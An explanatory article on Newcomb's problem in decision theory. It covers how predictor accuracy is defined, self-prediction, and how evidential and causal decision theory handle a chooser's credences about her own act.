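# Predictor accuracy and self-prediction in Newcomb's problem

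## The game, the accuracy figure and the chooser's view of herself

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when she is unsure of the outcomes. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both, and she keeps what is inside. Some time earlier, a Predictor (often called Omega) forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. The chooser knows all this and knows that the Predictor is reliable, but she cannot now change what the boxes hold.

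The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. In the table, A1 and A2 stand for the two acts and S1 and S2 for the two possible predictions.

| | S1: Predictor forecast one box | S2: Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A1: take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A2: take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each entry in the lower row is $1,000 larger than the entry above it, so taking both boxes is the dominant act, meaning that it pays more whatever the Predictor forecast. Yet people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both usually leave with a thousand. In the usual treatment, the chooser plays once, cares only about her own winnings and values money in proportion to its amount.

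Writers agree less about how reliable the Predictor must be than about the payoffs. Nozick wanted a Predictor that was almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this, and points out that later writers have mostly used lower figures than Nozick had in mind, several of them 90 per cent. Neal defines the accuracy figure, R, as both the probability that the Predictor forecast one box, given that the person takes one, and the probability that it forecast two boxes, given that the person takes both. This is accuracy conditional on the act, which can differ from the average success rate over all players.

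### Credence, conditional and unconditional

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 in rain. A conditional credence is a degree of belief in one thing on the supposition that another is true. In an example from the online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student is 90 per cent confident that she will pass an exam if she studies and 20 per cent confident that she will pass if she does not.

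Her confidence that she will pass depends on both figures and on how likely she thinks she is to study. If she thinks there is an even chance that she will study, her unconditional credence in passing is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will study, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The results differ only because her estimate of how likely she is to study has changed, since both calculations assume that studying helps her chances by the same amount.

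Newcomb's problem has the same three quantities. The chooser's act credence, p, is her probability that she will take one box. Her prediction credence, q, is her unconditional probability that the Predictor forecast one box, and so that the million is there. The third quantity, R, is a conditional probability. Probability theory defines the probability of S given A as the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which is defined only when the probability of A is above zero.

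### What the two theories compute

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by the payoff the chooser should expect on learning that she had performed it. It weights each payoff by the probability of the prediction conditional on the act:

V(A1) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0

V(A2) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At R = 0.9, one box is worth $900,000 and both boxes are worth $101,000, so EDT favours one box. It does so whenever V(A1) > V(A2), which means 1,000,000R > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, or R > 0.5005. A Predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore good enough. For a visible sum K and a hidden sum M, the threshold is 1/2 + K/(2M), so it rises to 0.55 when the hidden prize is only ten times the visible one.

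Causal decision theory (CDT) is based on the idea that a good choice should bring about a good outcome, and that an act is no better for merely being a sign of one. The textbook illustrates this with an imaginary friend who can see into the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the chooser richer. The friend would signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the chooser knows the advice before she gets it. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up rich, but reply that this is because those people faced a full box, much as business-class passengers tend to be wealthy without the ticket having made them so.

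In the formulas CDT weights each payoff by the unconditional probability of whatever the act cannot influence:

U(A1) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0

U(A2) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000 + q × 1,000,000

R does not appear, and the difference is $1,000 for every value of q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several versions of the theory. Robert Stalnaker's, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed, uses the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, the Predictor would have forecast one box". David Lewis's uses the probability of what he called dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how what a person cares about depends causally on what she does. In Newcomb's problem both versions use q, because the prediction is the same whichever act she performs.

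One can easily use R in a CDT calculation by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers a table whose columns are headed "right prediction" and "wrong prediction". Someone who weights the first column by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 gets $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, the same figures as EDT. The causal calculation instead needs the probability that the prediction would be right if she took one box, which is the probability that the Predictor forecast one box, q. For taking both boxes, it is 1 − q. With those weights, two-boxing again comes out $1,000 ahead.

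### From p and R to q

CDT needs q, and the description of the problem does not supply it. It supplies R. The chooser can get from one to the other in the way the student got her overall chance of passing, by averaging over what she might do:

q = pR + (1 − p)(1 − R)

The first term covers the case in which she takes one box and the Predictor foresaw it. The second covers the case in which she takes both and the Predictor wrongly expected one. The equation holds when R is accuracy conditional on each act; an average success rate would not license it. It is also the point at which self-prediction enters CDT, since p is her forecast of her own behaviour. At R = 0.9 it reduces to q = 0.1 + 0.8p, with these results:

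| p, credence in taking one box | q, credence that the million is there | U(A1) | U(A2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | $300,000 | $301,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

Both of EDT's figures are in this table, $900,000 in the bottom row and $101,000 in the top, because the evidential value of an act equals its causal expected utility computed on the supposition that the act is performed (Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). EDT compares figures from different rows, using for each act the beliefs the chooser has on the supposition that she performs it, while CDT compares the two figures within the row that matches her current beliefs about what she will choose.

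The equation also limits what she can coherently believe. As p runs from 0 to 1, q runs only from 1 − R to R. Together, q and R determine p, which equals (q + R − 1)/(2R − 1). If she holds that R is 0.9 for each act and is also 98 per cent sure that the opaque box is empty, then q = 0.02 and p would have to be −0.1, which is impossible. She must revise her view of the box or stop applying the 0.9 figure to her own case.

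### Self-consistent credences and ratifiable acts

Some values of p conflict with the choice CDT recommends. A chooser with p = 1 expects to take one box, computes q = 0.9, and finds that taking both is better by $1,000. If she follows CDT and knows that she does, she should not have been certain of one-boxing. An act credence is self-consistent when it gives positive probability only to acts that CDT rates best given that credence. In Newcomb's problem only p = 0 qualifies, because two-boxing is strictly better whatever the value of p. A credence between 0 and 1 could be self-consistent only if the two acts tied, which they never do.

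Richard Jeffrey, who built the leading evidential theory in 1965, amended it in 1983 with a related idea, ratifiability. On his account, a decision is ratifiable if the act it selects still has the highest expected value by the probabilities the person thinks she would have once she had finally decided on it. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes the resulting procedure as first eliminating the unratifiable acts, then maximizing expected utility among the rest. In Skyrms's formula, an act is ratifiable if its causal expected utility, computed on the supposition that she performs it, is at least as great as that of every alternative on the same supposition. One-boxing fails because, supposing that she takes one box, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one and $901,000 for taking both. Two-boxing passes because, supposing that she takes both, the expected payoff is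 $101,000 for taking both and $100,000 for taking one.

Jeffrey wanted his theory to make the same recommendations as CDT without building causation into it. His approach works in Newcomb's problem, though he later conceded that it does not work everywhere. His wording concerns a decision to act, while Skyrms's formula uses the supposition that the act is performed. The two can differ if a person might decide to act and then fail to do so.

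Skyrms gives a short proof connecting ratifiability with self-prediction. Suppose a chooser knows that she will take in some information, perhaps only the result of sitting and thinking, and then perform whichever act has the highest causal expected utility. She also knows which act each possible piece of information would lead to, including how she would break a tie. An act A is best given each piece of information that would lead her to it, so it is also best given only that one of those pieces will turn up. She knows that one of them will turn up exactly when she does A, so A is best given that she does A, which makes it ratifiable. This holds for any act to which she gives a positive probability.

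In Newcomb's problem, this means she must give one-boxing probability 0 before she begins to deliberate. Skyrms works through the case where she is certain that the Predictor is right, but the conclusion also holds at R = 0.9, because two-boxing is still the only ratifiable act. His assumptions about self-knowledge are strong. Ordinary people seldom know that they will maximize expected utility, and someone unsure of her own decision rule can coherently have a p well above zero.

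### Whether the chooser must recompute

A chooser may begin undecided and learn, as she deliberates, that she is inclined one way. Writers disagree about whether CDT then requires her to recompute q. On one view, she applies CDT once, to the credences she happens to have. On the other, her inclination is evidence like any other, and she should update on it and recalculate before acting. Lewis, in a passage that Neal quotes, insisted that expected utility be defined with unconditional credences, but that does not specify when she should evaluate them.

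The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the second view to Brian Skyrms and Ellery Eells, who modelled deliberation as a process in which a person revises the probabilities of her acts in light of each calculation, possibly until they stop changing. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have argued that in some problems this process ends with probability spread over several acts, while Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an act. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* applies such models to Newcomb's problem, with a chooser who learns from observing her own beliefs and desires.

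The dispute makes no difference to the choice between one box and two. Suppose a chooser starts at p = 0.5 with R = 0.9. Her expected winnings are $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both, so she leans towards both and p falls. At p = 0.2 the figures are $260,000 and $261,000, and as p approaches 0 they approach $100,000 and $101,000. Recomputing lowers her expected winnings by about $400,000 but doesn't change her choice. In problems without a dominant act, a shift in q can reverse the ranking, and then it matters a good deal whether she recomputes.

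The calculation just given varied p and held R at 0.9. Skyrms describes a model of deliberation that works this way, in which the probabilities of the acts change while the probabilities of the predictions conditional on the acts stay constant. He also considers a more general model in which the conditional probabilities change too, so their constancy is an assumption that needs defending in each case. Neal makes it part of his definition of the problem. He distinguishes between the accuracy an outside observer would calculate from the Predictor's record and the accuracy the chooser should assign in her own case, and he requires the two to match whatever else she knows, including that she is initially inclined to take one box.

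The straight line from p to q requires one fixed R to hold for every p the chooser might have, which is a strong requirement. Neal notes that a person facing a 90 per cent Predictor might suspect that she belongs to an unusual minority for whom the record is no guide, though this suspicion is harder to sustain at 99.99 per cent. Her own p raises a similar worry, because whatever makes her nearly certain of one act, or leaves her wavering between two, may also have made her easy or hard to predict. If so, R and p cannot vary independently, and the straight line no longer describes her situation.

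## A chooser who is certain she will take both boxes

Someone who follows CDT, knows that she does and has looked at the payoffs can be certain that she will take both boxes. Her act credence p is then 0. It is hard to say what it means to her to hear that the Predictor is 90 per cent accurate, because accuracy involves telling one-boxing from two-boxing, and she gives one-boxing no chance.

Nozick's original description, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), involves a being that has often predicted people's choices correctly and has never, so far as you know, been wrong about yours. You therefore believe that its next prediction will almost certainly be right. Nozick does not give a number for "almost certainly" there, and at least three different probabilities could serve as one.

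| Reading | Formula | What it means at R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | P(A1 and S1) + P(A2 and S2) = R | The Predictor is right about 90 per cent of all players |
| Accuracy given the act | P(S1 given A1) = P(S2 given A2) = R | It foresees 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers |
| Accuracy given the prediction | P(A1 given S1) = P(A2 given S2) = R | 90 per cent of those it expects to take one box do so, and likewise for both boxes |

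Medical tests have the same three figures: the share of all results that are correct, the share of sick people the test detects, and the share of positive results that come from sick people. These can differ widely when the disease is rare.

### Overall accuracy

If p = 0, the chooser is certain that A1 and S1 will not occur together, so she assigns the whole 0.9 to A2 and S2 occurring together. She is 90 per cent sure that the Predictor forecast two boxes, and q = 0.1. Her beliefs are coherent, but they do not determine what the Predictor would have forecast for someone who took one box.

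Overall accuracy does not even determine q for an undecided chooser. The two kinds of error have a total probability of 0.1, and p and q differ by the difference between the two error probabilities, so q can be up to 0.1 above or below p. At p = 0.5, q could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

According to Neal, Levi's objection in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) takes "highly accurate" to mean that the Predictor is usually right overall. Such a Predictor may not be accurate about each act if one act is much more common than the other. EDT needs the Predictor's accuracy for each act, so Levi argued that the problem has no determinate solution.

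Suppose 1,000 people play, of whom 100 take one box and 900 take both. The table compares two Predictors that each predict 900 players' choices correctly. Predictor Y has no skill and predicts that everyone will take both boxes.

| | Predictor X | Predictor Y |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers it foresees, out of 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Two-boxers it foresees, out of 900 | 810 | 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
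| EDT's value for one box | $900,000 | $0 |
| EDT's value for both boxes | $101,000 | $1,000 |

EDT favours one box against X and both against Y. A chooser who knows only the overall figure can't tell which she faces, so she can't tell which choice EDT favours. Under CDT, the ambiguity that Levi found affects only how much she expects to win, because CDT favours both boxes in either case.

### Accuracy given the act

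Neal defines R as accuracy given the act, and the straight-line equation for q relies on this definition. The certain two-boxer accepts one half of it, P(S2 given A2) = 0.9, and since she is sure of A2, this again gives q = 0.1. The other half, P(S1 given A1), is undefined for her because the ratio that defines it is 0/0.

CDT does not require the missing value of P(S1 given A1), because it uses q to evaluate both acts. EDT cannot rate one-boxing without it. One-boxing fails the ratifiability test whatever the value is, although the test seems to require one because it compares the acts on the supposition that she takes one box. If P(S1 given A1) were x, one-boxing would be worth 1,000,000x on that supposition and two-boxing would be worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, which is more for every x.

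Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, use the undefined ratio to argue that nobody can even understand the problem. They say a rational chooser gives one-boxing probability zero unless she accepts that the million is likely given one-boxing. She can accept that only if the conditional probability is well defined, which requires her to already give one-boxing a nonzero probability, and therefore to have already accepted the claim.

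The circularity they describe is probably harmless. An undecided chooser, with p = 0.5, gives one-boxing a positive probability and accepts the 0.9 figure at the same time, without having to establish either first. The argument has more force against a chooser whose p is 0, but her p is 0 because she follows CDT, not because of the circularity. She would give one-boxing zero probability even if she thought the million likely given one-boxing.

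*Newcomb's problem is incoherent*, a blog post by thiagovscoelho (2026), makes a related argument that four assumptions cannot all hold: we know that the Predictor is accurate, we know that we will do what we think best, we know what we think best, and we do not know the prediction. Anyone who knows the first three things can work out the prediction, which contradicts the fourth assumption. The argument is right if the chooser knows that the Predictor is correct. At R = 0.9, however, the same reasoning makes her only 90 per cent sure that the opaque box is empty, so she still does not know what is in it and her beliefs are consistent.

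### Accuracy given the prediction

A chooser who accepts accuracy given the prediction treats the forecast as evidence about what she will do. If she learned that the Predictor had forecast one box, she would become 90 per cent sure of taking one, and if she learned that it had forecast two, she would be 10 per cent sure of it. Averaging over the two forecasts gives

p = qR + (1 − q)(1 − R)

which is the earlier equation with p and q exchanged. At R = 0.9 it becomes p = 0.1 + 0.8q. Since q lies between 0 and 1, p must lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

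A chooser who is certain she will take both boxes therefore contradicts herself if she accepts this figure for her own case, even if it is true of past players. She would stay certain whichever forecast she learned of, and if it was one box, she would conclude that the Predictor had made a mistake. So her P(A1 given S1) is 0 and her P(A2 given S2) is 1, and neither is 0.9. (If she is also certain of the forecast, one of these is undefined and the other still has the wrong value.)

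"90 per cent reliable" can mean accuracy given the act or accuracy given the prediction, so the two are easily confused. Suppose that 100 players take one box and 900 take both, and that Predictor X correctly predicts the choices of 90 per cent of each group. It predicts that 180 players will take one box, and 90 of them do. It predicts that the other 820 will take both, and 810 of them do. Its predictions of one-boxing are therefore right half the time, and its predictions of two-boxing are right almost 99 per cent of the time.

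If R is below 1, a chooser can hold both figures at once only if she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. Let p be her probability that she takes one box, and q her probability that the Predictor predicts one box. The probability that she takes one box and the Predictor predicted it is Rp by accuracy given the act and Rq by accuracy given the prediction, so p = q. The probability that she takes one box when the Predictor predicted two is (1 − R)p by accuracy given the act and (1 − R)(1 − q) by accuracy given the prediction, so p = 1 − q. Both equations hold only at p = q = 1/2.

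If the chooser leans even slightly toward either act, the Predictor's accuracy given its forecast no longer equals its accuracy given her act. Suppose her probability of taking one box, p, is 0.6 and accuracy given the act stays at 0.9. A forecast of one box is then right with probability 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, and a forecast of two boxes with probability 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. At p = 0.01, a forecast of one box is right only one time in twelve. Anyone who describes a Predictor as 90 per cent accurate in both senses has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the chooser considers the two acts equally likely.

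### Repairing the undefined probability

Allowing a small chance of error is the simplest way to give P(S1 given A1) a value, and it is also more realistic. The chooser might lose concentration or reach for the wrong box, so her p is 0.001 rather than 0. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* considers Ralph Wedgwood's proposal to discard any option that a person is certain she will not carry out. It objects that we cannot assume such certainty about every irrational option, because the discarding rule would then make the rest of decision theory unnecessary.

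A small chance of error means the ratio is defined, but not that it is 0.9. In an example from an online discussion, Alf is 99 per cent sure that he will take both boxes, because he thinks that is the right answer. He regards the Predictor as a good judge of character who will see that he is a two-boxer. If he took one box on an odd impulse, the Predictor would not have foreseen it, and he would get nothing.

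The Predictor has a reason to treat Alf this way if it cares about being right overall. Suppose it has a simulation that correctly predicts whichever act Alf will choose with probability 0.9, but it could ignore the simulation and mark Alf as a two-boxer.

| Method | One box, foreseen | One box, missed | Both boxes, foreseen | Both boxes, missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.90 |
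| "A clear two-boxer" | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

Ignoring the simulation and always predicting that the chooser will take both boxes cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Similarly, a forecaster in a desert who has a 90 per cent accurate model of rainfall does better to ignore it and always predict a dry day. Ignoring the simulation is more accurate for any chooser whose chance of taking one box is below the simulation's error rate. Alf believes that he faces this cruder method, so EDT also tells him to take both boxes, since he would expect to get nothing from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. The example is Levi's base-rate problem applied to one person's credences about himself.

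Another participant in the discussion replied that a rare event need not be hard to predict. A fire alarm is silent almost every day, yet someone who understands fire alarms can confidently predict that it will sound if there is a fire. If the causes of Alf's odd impulse are already present in his brain when the Predictor examines him, the Predictor might foresee the impulse as reliably as anything else he does. If the impulse comes from a chance event in his brain after the examination, the Predictor could not have foreseen it. So P(S1 given A1) depends on how the unlikely act would come about, which Alf's certainty does not settle.

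*Two-boxing is irrational* argues that someone who is undecided about what he will do, and who gives the million a high probability conditional on one-boxing, can reasonably say that he would get a million if he took one box and has no reason to say that he would get nothing. Alf does have a reason to say he would get nothing, because he has a settled view about what he will do and thinks the Predictor has seen it.

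Another repair keeps p at exactly 0 and changes the theory of probability. In systems that go back to Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, conditional probability is basic, and a person may have a credence in S1 given A1 even when A1 has probability zero. For comparison, if a computer picks a point at random in a square, the point has zero probability of lying exactly on the vertical centre line, but if it does, it has a 1/2 chance of being in the top half. Similarly, the certain two-boxer can hold that P(S1 given A1) = 0.9. The multiplication rule still holds, because P(S1 and A1) = 0.9 × 0 = 0.

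The drawback is that her other beliefs no longer constrain the value. She could put it at 0.9, 0.1 or 0 without changing p, q or any other unconditional probability. She needs some other reason to choose 0.9, most naturally the Predictor's record with other people.

The outside observer in Neal's definition calculates R from that record. The frequency for one-boxers is well defined as long as some people have taken one box, and Neal's conditions ensure this by ruling out any selection of players that removes everyone who makes one of the two choices. He notes that if all the players were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike and the Predictor's job would be trivial.

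The record supplies a number, but that alone does not give the chooser a conditional credence. Neal requires her conditional credence to match the record, but if she is certain she will take both boxes, the ratio for one-boxing is still 0/0. He allows a margin of error around R, but an undefined quantity cannot fall within any margin. He also cannot treat her as an exception, because he holds that the conditions must be satisfied for people who follow the decision procedures the problem is meant to test. His definition therefore also needs one of the other repairs. A small chance of error fits his realistic approach best, provided that the unlikely act would come from the sort of deliberation that leads other people to take one box, not from a slip of the hand.

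### Is the problem underspecified?

A more radical diagnosis is that the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers comes from an incomplete description. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, note that one can factor the joint probability of act and prediction in two ways, and they assign one to each side. A character they call Fearful starts from the act. The chooser sets p, the probability that she takes only one box. The Predictor sets the probability of each forecast given each act, and neither can interfere with the other. At an accuracy of R = 0.9, her expected payoff is 900,000p + 101,000(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1.

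Realist starts from the prediction. The Predictor sets q, and the chooser sets the probability that she takes one box. That probability doesn't depend on the forecast, so whatever q is, her expected payoff is highest when the probability is 0 and she always takes both boxes. Each character maximizes expected payoff and is right about his own game. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone says which game it describes.

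Their proof that the games are incompatible is short. Suppose that the Predictor has the same accuracy R, above 1/2, for each act, and that p lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the forecast made no difference to the probability of one-boxing, the odds of one-boxing against two-boxing would be the same after either forecast:

Rp / [(1 − R)(1 − p)] = (1 − R)p / [R(1 − p)]

Cancelling p and 1 − p leaves R² = (1 − R)², which is true only at R = 1/2. So if the Predictor is accurate, the act can be independent of the forecast only if p is 0 or 1. This holds whether R is 0.6 or 0.99, which is why they call the accuracy of the prediction irrelevant.

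The certain two-boxer is one of the two exceptions. With p = 0, P(S2 given A2) and P(S2) are both 0.9, and her act is independent of the forecast because it does not vary. Wolpert and Benford avoid the undefined ratio by setting the product of P(A1) and P(S1 given A1) to zero whenever P(A1) is zero, so they require accuracy only for acts that might happen. They add that someone who can choose only p = 0 or p = 1 does better with p = 1, as Fearful would. A causal decision theorist would reject that comparison, because she would regard the chooser's certainty as evidence of the forecast and not as a way to change it.

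Wolpert and Benford repeated their main claims in a 2013 journal article, *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*. *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, published in the same journal in 2020, built on that article. The 2020 paper offers "a crucial correction to their formal proof", according to its abstract, which appears in *New publication in Synthese*, a notice from the Warsaw research centre ICFO. The paper starts from a rule of probability: if the forecast carries no information about the act, the act carries none about the forecast. It argues that two-boxers must accept that the forecast carries no information about the act, because they think the choice is causally independent of the forecast. One-boxers think the act does carry information about the forecast, because they think the forecast is accurate. The paper concludes that the two sides assume different probabilities, and that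 the apparent dilemma disappears once the problem supplies the missing causal information.

The weak step is the inference from causal independence to probabilistic independence. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but a storm is more likely when one is falling. Neal makes this objection to Wolpert and Benford, saying that their second interpretation discards the problem's defining feature, that the Predictor has some skill. A two-boxer can fully accept that skill. At p = 0.5, she can hold that P(S1 given A1) is 0.9 and that q is 0.5, and still weigh her options by q because she thinks her act does not influence the boxes. Realist's assumption is much stronger than CDT requires, and the 2020 argument does not fix this.

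Neal replies to Levi that it is natural to require accuracy given each act, because this measures the Predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way. This works well as a stipulation, and the EDT calculation requires it. It is less obvious that a player would understand the figure this way without being told. Someone who hears only that the Predictor has been right nine times out of ten has heard an overall figure, and Predictor Y could truthfully claim the same one.

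### Why CDT's advice stays the same

CDT still recommends taking both boxes. If accuracy given the act is 0.9, the expected payoff from both boxes rises from $101,000 at p = 0 to $901,000 at p = 1, but it is always $1,000 more than the expected payoff from one box. The chooser therefore need not know q or decide which reading of "90 per cent accurate" is right.

The advice to take both boxes still holds for a chooser who is certain she will do so and who insists on accuracy given the prediction. No set of probabilities fits her beliefs, so strictly she has no expected payoffs to compare. She can still compare the acts under each possible prediction, and two-boxing is dominant because it pays more in both cases.

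Dominance reasoning of this kind can fail. A student might argue that she will be happier not having studied whether she passes or fails, but this is a bad argument because studying affects whether she passes. CDT permits the reasoning in Newcomb's problem because the choice cannot affect what is in the boxes. A defender of EDT will say that causal independence is not enough, since the choice is still evidence about what is in them. This is the original disagreement between CDT and EDT, and neither side's position depends on whether p can be 0.

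The certain chooser lacks a reliable account of how her prospects depend on her own intentions. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco traces "decision dependence" to CDT's central equation together with Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for revising beliefs when evidence shifts some probabilities without making anything certain. The rule keeps conditional probabilities fixed, so to work out what she would expect at p = 1/2, the chooser needs the value of P(S1 given A1), which her certainty left undefined. If it is 0.9, two-boxing is worth $501,000 at p = 1/2. If the Predictor would have had no sign that she was going to take one box by a fluke, so that the value is 0.1, then q is 0.1 for every p and two-boxing is always worth $101,000.

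The gap would matter if she had to decide how much to pay to play. At p = 0 she should pay up to $101,000, while someone who is undecided and trusts the 0.9 figure for both acts should pay up to about $500,000. The gap could also matter if someone offered her a bet that pays only if she takes just one box, which she is sure she will not do. "Bets against the predictor" covers such bets.

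## A chooser who knows how the prediction was made

Even an undecided chooser may find that the Predictor's record does not apply to her, because she knows how it makes its forecasts. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show in which an oracle named Cassandra interviews the contestants and forecasts their choices correctly 99 per cent of the time. A single parent takes only the opaque box and wins $1,000,000. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy whose classmates have just scoffed at the parent's choice. She tells the host that Cassandra asked her only one question, about her being a philosophy student. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

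Neal points out that the student can work out what is in the opaque box before she chooses. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and that Cassandra knew only that she was a philosophy student. Suppose that 99 in 100 philosophy students take both, and that Cassandra forecasts two boxes for all of them. Cassandra's forecasts are then 99 per cent accurate, but this student's opaque box is empty whatever she chooses. The forecast about her is certain to be wrong if she takes one box and certain to be right if she takes both. EDT therefore values one box at $0 and both at $1,000, and recommends taking both, as CDT does. Neal compares her position to a version of the game with two transparent boxes, where most defenders of either theory would take both.

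Viger and colleagues use the story to introduce an argument for one-boxing. They assume that Cassandra's success is no accident, so something in a contestant's psychology must lead to both the choice and the forecast. They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to skip it will hit the ball badly, because the swing is a single movement. Similarly, they argue, the only reliable way to get the million into the box is to be disposed to take one box and then to do so.

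The student's psychology could affect the forecast only through her answer to Cassandra's question, and she knows what she answered. Once she takes that answer into account, her choice gives her no further information about what Cassandra predicted. The argument from a common cause therefore works only if the chooser doesn't know this much about the cause.

Neal tries to repair the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who has just started her course and has not heard what philosophers think about Newcomb's problem. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of what such students do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But if she thinks her background makes her unusual, the difficulty returns, because Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

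### The observer's accuracy and the chooser's

Neal's requirement that the Predictor's record match the chooser's own accuracy figure combines two conditions. Condition (i) is that the record shows accuracy R given each act. Condition (k) is about what the chooser should believe. If C means that the forecast is correct and B is everything she knows that might bear on it, then

P(C given A1 and B) = P(C given A2 and B) = R

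B includes the rules of the game, R itself and anything the student knows about the Predictor's method. It also includes private facts, such as that she hated her decision theory course or has just remembered an argument for taking both boxes. Cassandra could satisfy condition (i) at 99 per cent, as long as philosophy students who take one box are rare among one-boxers as a whole, but condition (k) would still fail for the student.

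EDT and CDT can still disagree when condition (k) fails. Let a be the chooser's probability that the forecast is right if she takes one box, and b her probability that it is right if she takes both. Under EDT, one box is worth 1,000,000a and both boxes are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − b), so EDT favours one box whenever a + b is greater than 1.001. If something she knows screens off her act from the forecast, as it does for the philosophy student, the sum is exactly 1 and EDT favours both boxes. In other cases, R may be the wrong figure for her but a + b may still exceed 1.001, so that EDT and CDT disagree.

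### Prediction by category

Neal describes a Predictor that needs no extraordinary powers. It sorts people into categories, using facts such as education, birthplace or brain volume, and estimates what share of each category takes one box. In one of his examples, 80 per cent of people are in a category where 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent are in a category where 55 per cent do. If the Predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. It can make these rates equal, at about 77 per cent, by also forecasting one box for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger category.

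Estimating the shares takes some deceit, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. The Predictor tells a sample of people that it has a certain accuracy, watches what they choose and checks whether it could have achieved that accuracy with them. If not, it repeats the process with new people and a lower figure until the claim is true. Neal concedes that there might be no figure above 0.5 that works, since what people are told could change how they choose, but he thinks this unlikely.

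An experiment published by Shafir and Tversky in 1992 gives some support. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

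Suppose a chooser in the 77 per cent example knows all these figures but not her own category, perhaps because it depends on her brain volume or her genes. Whichever choice she makes, she should be 77 per cent sure that the Predictor foresaw it, so condition (k) holds exactly. If she has no other information about herself, her p is the overall share of one-boxers, 0.15, and the straight-line equation correctly gives q = 0.31.

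If she learns that she is in the larger category, her p falls to 0.05 and the equation gives q = 0.26. The true value of q is 0.139, because that is how often the Predictor forecasts one box for people in her category, whatever they go on to do. If she learns that she is in the smaller category, q is 1. EDT then recommends taking both boxes in either category, as it does for the philosophy student.

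Many choosers would know something in between, such as their own category but not how its members tend to choose. Neal models this by first treating every possible share of one-boxers as equally likely, then discarding combinations that would make the Predictor's stated accuracy impossible. Taking one box is then evidence that people in the chooser's category tend to take one box, and therefore that the Predictor forecast one box for her. The table shows some of his results for a Predictor whose record gives R = 0.7. The last row shows the general case of a known forecasting rule.

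| What the chooser knows | Accuracy given one box | Accuracy given both |
|---|---|---|
| How each category chooses and what the Predictor does with it, but not which is hers | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Her category, which contains half of all people | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Her category, which contains 20 per cent of people | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Her category, which contains half of all people, and a private trait that 20 per cent share | 0.56 | 0.56 |
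| Her category, which contains 20 per cent of people, with an expectation that both categories lean towards two boxes, the other more strongly | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Her category, and the chance x that the Predictor forecasts one box for it | x | 1 − x |

When the two categories are the same size and she has no reason to expect their members to choose differently, learning which category she is in doesn't help her. The record is less informative for someone in a small category because it mostly reflects people in the large one. In the fifth row the figures are far from 0.7 and from each other, but they add up to 1.06, so EDT still favours taking one box, with an expected payoff of $769,000 against $714,000 for taking both.

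Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to condition (k). He models it as a trait that the Predictor cannot see, such as having read Nozick's paper. If the chooser does not know how common any of the groups are and has no reason to treat them differently, her figure returns to 0.7. If she expects slightly different things of them, her figure in his simulations is between about 0.64 and 0.74. The Predictor can help by keeping its categories secret or by making them narrow enough that an unusual trait may be common within them.

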